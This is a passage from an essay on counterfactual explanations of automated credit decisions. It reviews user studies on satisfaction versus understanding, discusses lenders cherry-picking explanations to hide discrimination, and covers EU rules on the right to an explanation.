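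Four later experiments compared the same two kinds of explanation. In the first, 177 people rated 16 explanations one at a time and then predicted the app's decisions on 16 new cases. Again, they found counterfactuals more helpful but predicted about equally well with either kind. Some used the alcohol app. The others saw the same cases relabelled as chemicals, with pH in place of units of alcohol, and an app that judged whether each chemical was safe to handle. People correctly predicted 66% of the alcohol decisions and 56% of the chemical ones, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

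In the second experiment, 173 people imagined themselves in the new cases and decided whether they would drive or handle the chemical. This time, the counterfactual group's decisions agreed with the app's more often than the causal group's did. They were about 15 percentage points more accurate on the safe cases but about eight points less accurate on the dangerous ones. The researchers suggest that explanations help most when they mention a bad outcome. But the same pattern would appear if counterfactuals made people more willing to go ahead without making them better at telling safe cases from dangerous ones. Since driving over the limit is the worse mistake, the higher overall score is not clearly an improvement.

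In the last two experiments, with 370 people in total, the app got every case wrong and gave explanations that matched its wrong answers. People no longer significantly preferred counterfactuals. They also rated the explanations much less helpful for alcohol than for chemicals, because they could see that drinking on an empty stomach doesn't keep anyone under the limit but had no way to spot a similar error about pH. Ratings are therefore more informative when they come from people who know the subject.

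Other studies have found gaps between people's impressions and their performance, in both directions. Warren and colleagues describe a study by Jasper van der Waa and colleagues in which people using an app for insulin doses felt that contrastive rules had helped them understand it, but predicted its advice no better than people without explanations. They also tended to follow that advice even when it was wrong. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025) cite the reverse result from Xinru Wang and Ming Yin, whose participants predicted a model better after seeing counterfactuals but did not reliably trust it more. In the alien-feeding games, too, the groups that performed better did not rate their feedback more highly.

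### Why people overrate their understanding

One likely cause is what psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood devices such as zips, cylinder locks and helicopters. Most people rated their understanding towards the top of a seven-point scale. When they tried to write out how each device works, step by step, they realised how little they knew and lowered their ratings. They lowered them again after a practical question, such as how to pick the lock.

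Explanations of AI decisions can produce the same illusion. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) describes a study by Michael Chromik and colleagues in which people, especially those new to the subject, overestimated what they had learned from explanations of single decisions. They rated their understanding lower after a test. An applicant who learns that another $5,000 in savings would have got her the loan knows one fact about the model, but she may feel that she knows how it works.

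Shymanski and colleagues also tested whether people would be satisfied with an explanation that contains no new information, which they call placebic. Their 189 American participants chose the age at which fictional people should start drawing Social Security, the state pension, to receive the most over their lifetimes. After each of ten practice problems, one group saw only the best answer. A second group also read an empty explanation, such as that filing at 70 would bring this person the most benefits in the long run. A third group saw the answer with a useful explanation, such as that this person will live a long time and should file late to get higher monthly payments. Shymanski and colleagues call the useful explanations "actionable", by which they mean informative, not that they describe a change the person could make. Everyone then solved ten new problems without help.

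| Average error, in years | No explanation | Empty | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 3.23 | 3.36 | 2.95 |
| Test | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |

People given useful explanations made significantly smaller errors in the test than people given empty ones. They also made smaller errors than people given no explanations, and although that difference was not quite significant (p = 0.07), they earned significantly higher bonuses for accuracy. Yet people given useful and empty explanations were about equally satisfied with the program, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. People rated the useful explanations as slightly more helpful, but the study was too small to confirm or rule out a difference.

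Empty explanations have limits, however. The people who read them were no more satisfied with the practice section than the people who read nothing.

Ratings depended more on how well people had done. People with smaller errors in the test rated the practice section more highly (a correlation of −0.39) and found the explanations more helpful (−0.32). The program had shown them their error after every problem, so some may have been rating their own success.

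### What earns a high rating

Domnich and colleagues studied which qualities make people satisfied with a counterfactual explanation. They asked 206 people to rate 30 explanations for overall satisfaction and seven other qualities, and analysed the ratings from 196 of them. They fitted a formula that predicts satisfaction from the seven other ratings. The table shows how much predicted satisfaction changes when one of those seven ratings rises by a point and the others stay the same.

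| Quality | What people judged | Change in satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Whether the changes would bring about the desired outcome | +0.36 |
| Feasibility | Whether the changes are practical and realistic | +0.36 |
| Completeness | Whether the explanation is sufficient | +0.17 |
| Complexity | Where it falls between too simple and too complex | +0.08 |
| Consistency | Whether its parts fit together | +0.07 |
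| Fairness | Whether it is unbiased and avoids sensitive features | +0.02, not significant |
| Understandability | Whether the phrasing is clear | −0.07 |

The seven ratings together accounted for 76% of the variation in satisfaction. Without trust and feasibility, the other five still accounted for 58%, largely because people who liked an explanation tended to rate it highly on almost everything. This overlap also makes the small figure for fairness hard to interpret. Every explanation that scored low on fairness also scored low on satisfaction, but the formula may have counted that effect under other ratings. The rating patterns of people with medical or machine-learning backgrounds differed from everyone else's, so a bank could not assume its customers and auditors want the same thing.

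The wording of the main question probably influenced the result. Participants rated how effectively each scenario explained "how to reach a different outcome". That question is about recourse, so it makes sense that realistic and believable changes did well, but it doesn't measure whether people understood the model. "Trust" here means only a belief that the changes would work, so an invalid counterfactual that sounded convincing could score as highly as a valid one.

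Rating all 30 explanations took people 42 minutes on average, so the same team, Domnich, Välja and colleagues, tried to automate the job in *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*. They sorted the average ratings into low, medium and high and trained language models to predict the category. The best trained models were right 85% of the time on ratings left out of training, and the best one was right 81% of the time when the explanations were also left out. Without this training, the best results were 63% and 59%.

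On the new explanations, the best model got 88% of the satisfaction ratings right but only 67% for feasibility and 50% for trust, the two qualities most closely tied to satisfaction. These percentages are rough because the test contained only six new explanations. The team also trained a model to imitate each of four participants. It matched three about 90% of the time but the fourth only 66%.

The researchers warn that developers who optimise explanations for such a model might "game" it, producing results that suit the model rather than the users. Better predictions would not remove this danger, because a model that predicted people's ratings perfectly would still have given the empty pension explanations about the same satisfaction score as the useful ones.

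### What a popular explanation can leave out

Suppose the bank's model adds $25,000 to the score of anyone with a parent who went to university, and our applicant's parents did not. She would have got the loan if she had saved another $5,000, or if her mother had gone to university. The second explanation is useless as advice, and people seldom imagine changing things that nobody controlled. If its feasibility rating were 1 instead of 5, the formula would predict 1.4 points less satisfaction from the lower rating alone. A bank that chose explanations by predicted satisfaction would therefore rarely show it, although only the second explanation reveals what is wrong with the model.

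Choosing the alternative that seems normal can also build an existing injustice into the explanation. *Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions* (2023) cites an estimate that the median Black family in the United States had $24,000 of wealth in 2019, and the median white family $188,000. If a bank compares a Black applicant's savings with those of other Black customers, low savings may look normal, and the normality rule will select some other feature to change. If the bank compares her with all customers, the rule will select her savings, but the explanation will present a widespread inequality as something unusual about her. The bank has to choose one of these comparisons, and it can't learn from customer surveys which is fair.

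A dishonest provider can justify a selective explanation by saying that people prefer it. The provider may have many explanations to choose from. In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, ten algorithms gave widely varying explanations for one applicant in an Australian credit dataset. In a fictional example from *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026), a lender named Bob tells Alice that she needed a higher income and two more years of work. She gets a raise, reapplies two years later and receives the loan. Bob never mentions that her first application would also have succeeded if she were a man. Alice would probably have rated his explanation highly, since it was feasible and it worked.

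Hinns and colleagues define cherry-picking as showing any explanation other than the one that comes first under the provider's own ranking rule. Bob claimed to prefer explanations that change fewer features, so he broke his own rule. But a provider can look at the candidate explanations before announcing a rule. In another of their examples, a lender refuses a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. The search finds five valid changed inputs.

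| Changed input | Features changed | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Income €28,000, male | 2 | 1.044 |
| Income €26,000, permanent job, aged 31 | 3 | 1.025 |
| Income €35,000, male, aged 32 | 3 | 1.470 |
| Income €30,000, permanent job, aged 35 | 3 | 1.500 |
| Income €30,000, male, permanent job, aged 35 | 4 | 1.803 |

Under a rule that favours the fewest changes, the lender should show the first case, which would reveal that gender matters. If the lender instead announces that it ranks cases by distance, the second case comes first and the explanation no longer mentions gender. Nobody would find this suspicious, because distance is a standard measure.

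The lender can also influence the result by choosing which candidates to list. The distances in this example depend on the range of each feature among the candidates. If the lender left out the two cases aged 35, a difference of one year would count for more. The distance of the second case would rise to 1.122, and the case that changes gender would come first under both rules.

Hinns and colleagues found that outside auditors have little chance of detecting cherry-picking. Even an auditor with full access to the procedure may fail, because legitimate choices of method and settings often change proximity, plausibility and sparsity more than cherry-picking does. Reproducing the lender's explanation doesn't rule out cherry-picking either, since the lender may have produced and discarded others.

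### Using preference as a tie-breaker

The objections rule out letting preferences decide everything, but preferences can still play a smaller role. The bank could first discard every invalid case, then keep only the cases that suit the applicant's purpose, and use preferences to choose among those. If our applicant wants the loan next year and could manage either the extra savings or a mixture of savings and salary, the bank can show the option she finds clearer. But if she suspects discrimination, the bank should show her the case about her mother's degree, even if people rate it poorly in surveys.

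A longer list of cases would protect Alice only if someone other than the bank helped choose them. Bob could have given her five explanations without mentioning gender. A better list would include one case that she can act on and one that changes a feature the bank should not use. She could choose that feature herself, as in Huang and Grote's proposal to let people ask a limited number of "what if" questions.

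The bank should also disclose how it chooses, but a rule it announces afterwards is worth little, as the five candidates show. Hinns and colleagues recommend standard, reproducible procedures and limits on the provider's choices over attempts to catch cherry-picking later. For example, a lender could register its search method, distance measure, random seed and tie-breaking rule with a regulator before it receives any applications. The regulator could then rerun the procedure on a sample of refusals and check that each applicant received the case that came first. This would not be enough without the list's second case, because a lender could register a rule that never changes gender.

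### Explanations as evidence of fairness

In 2016, the *Los Angeles Times* described a man named Joseph who could not get a credit card from Bank of America despite an excellent credit score of 820. The bank's letter mentioned another score, from a company called SageStream, which did not satisfactorily explain to him how it had calculated that score. *Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions* uses his case to argue that people affected by a decision mainly need to know whether it was fair, and that explanations are valuable to them as evidence of this.

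On this view, an explanation needs positive evidence that a change within the person's control would have led to a better decision, and negative evidence that changing an irrelevant attribute, such as race or gender, would not have. Both requirements follow from the principle that an institution may treat people differently only because of things they could plausibly control. The positive evidence is stronger when the change requires less sacrifice. A rejected loan applicant who only had to pay off $2,000 of debt has less reason to complain than one who had to pay off $5,000 and change careers.

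For the positive part, fairness and preference mostly agree. The paper describes experiments by Vittorio Girotto and colleagues about a student who can win chocolates by solving a multiplication problem. She picks one of two sealed envelopes, gets the harder problem and fails. When asked how things could have gone better, most people say she could have picked the other envelope. They rarely mention that the researcher could have let her use a calculator, which was outside her control.

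Following people's preferences would be unlikely to produce the negative part, because it describes a change that leaves the decision unchanged. The usual search methods would not produce it either, since they look only for changes that alter the decision. The bank would have to test for it deliberately.

The check can also miss discrimination. In the earlier example, a hidden deduction raised the savings our applicant needed but did not decide her case. The bank should therefore report both whether the decision would change and how the score or the required savings would change.

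Another difficulty is that race is connected with other features in a record. Critics cited in the paper object that changing only the entry for race leaves those features unchanged. The paper replies that the check should change the features that best predict race. This makes the test more demanding, but someone must then decide which features to include.

The paper treats advice about what to do next as inessential. That seems too strong, because an applicant who accepts that the refusal was fair may still want the loan.

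### What European law asks for

The EU's highest court has ruled that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation, contrary to Wachter and colleagues' 2017 reading. The case, C-203/22, began when an Austrian mobile-phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, such an explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can tell which of her personal data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. The court adds that it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result, which is the information a counterfactual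 provides.

So the court encourages counterfactuals without requiring them, and a company still has considerable freedom to choose which ones to give. But the court's standard is understanding, and a customer can be satisfied with an explanation without understanding the decision. A counterfactual about savings would probably not be enough on its own if the model had also used her parents' education, because she would not learn from it that the company had used that information.

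A company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests. This could help with cherry-picking, because an authority that sees the model can look for explanations the company left out.

The EU's AI Act, a separate law adopted in 2024, also gives people a right to an explanation. Article 86 covers decisions that seriously affect someone and rely on certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The affected person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, unless other EU law already provides for one. This right was originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many of the rules on high-risk systems, so lenders and applicants should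 check the current timetable.

### A test that puts prediction first

A bank that wants explanations people both like and learn from has to measure liking and learning separately, and the order of the steps matters. If people rate an explanation as soon as they have read it, the illusion of explanatory depth may inflate their ratings. If they find out how well they did before rating it, their success may influence the rating, as it seems to have done in the pension experiment. The following test avoids both problems.

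1. The researchers pick two rules for choosing contrast cases, such as the closest case and the most normal one. They decide in advance how large a difference in prediction accuracy would matter.
2. They divide participants at random into four groups, and all four see the same decisions. Two groups also see contrast cases, one chosen by each rule. The third reads empty explanations, and the fourth reads none.
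3. They take the explanations away and ask everyone to predict the model's decisions on new cases. Some of these cases should depend on a feature that people would not expect the model to use.
4. Without revealing the right answers, they ask participants how satisfied they are and how well they think they understand the model.
5. They tell participants their scores and ask the second question again. A large drop in the ratings means that people had overestimated what they knew.

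This tests understanding, but the other purposes need their own tasks. To test recourse, researchers could ask each participant to plan a change to an application, then run the changed application through the model. To test whether explanations help people contest decisions, they could build a hidden penalty into the model and count how many participants find it.

If one rule leads to clearly better predictions, a bank that wants its customers to understand the model should use that rule and try to improve the wording, even if customers like its explanations less. If the two rules are equivalent, the bank can follow people's preferences, but a non-significant difference is not enough to show equivalence. If scores varied as much as in the SafeLimit experiment, researchers would need about 140 people per group to show that two equally good rules differ by less than three percentage points.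 If neither rule does better than the empty explanations, high ratings are not evidence that customers understand the model, and the bank should not present them to a regulator as such.
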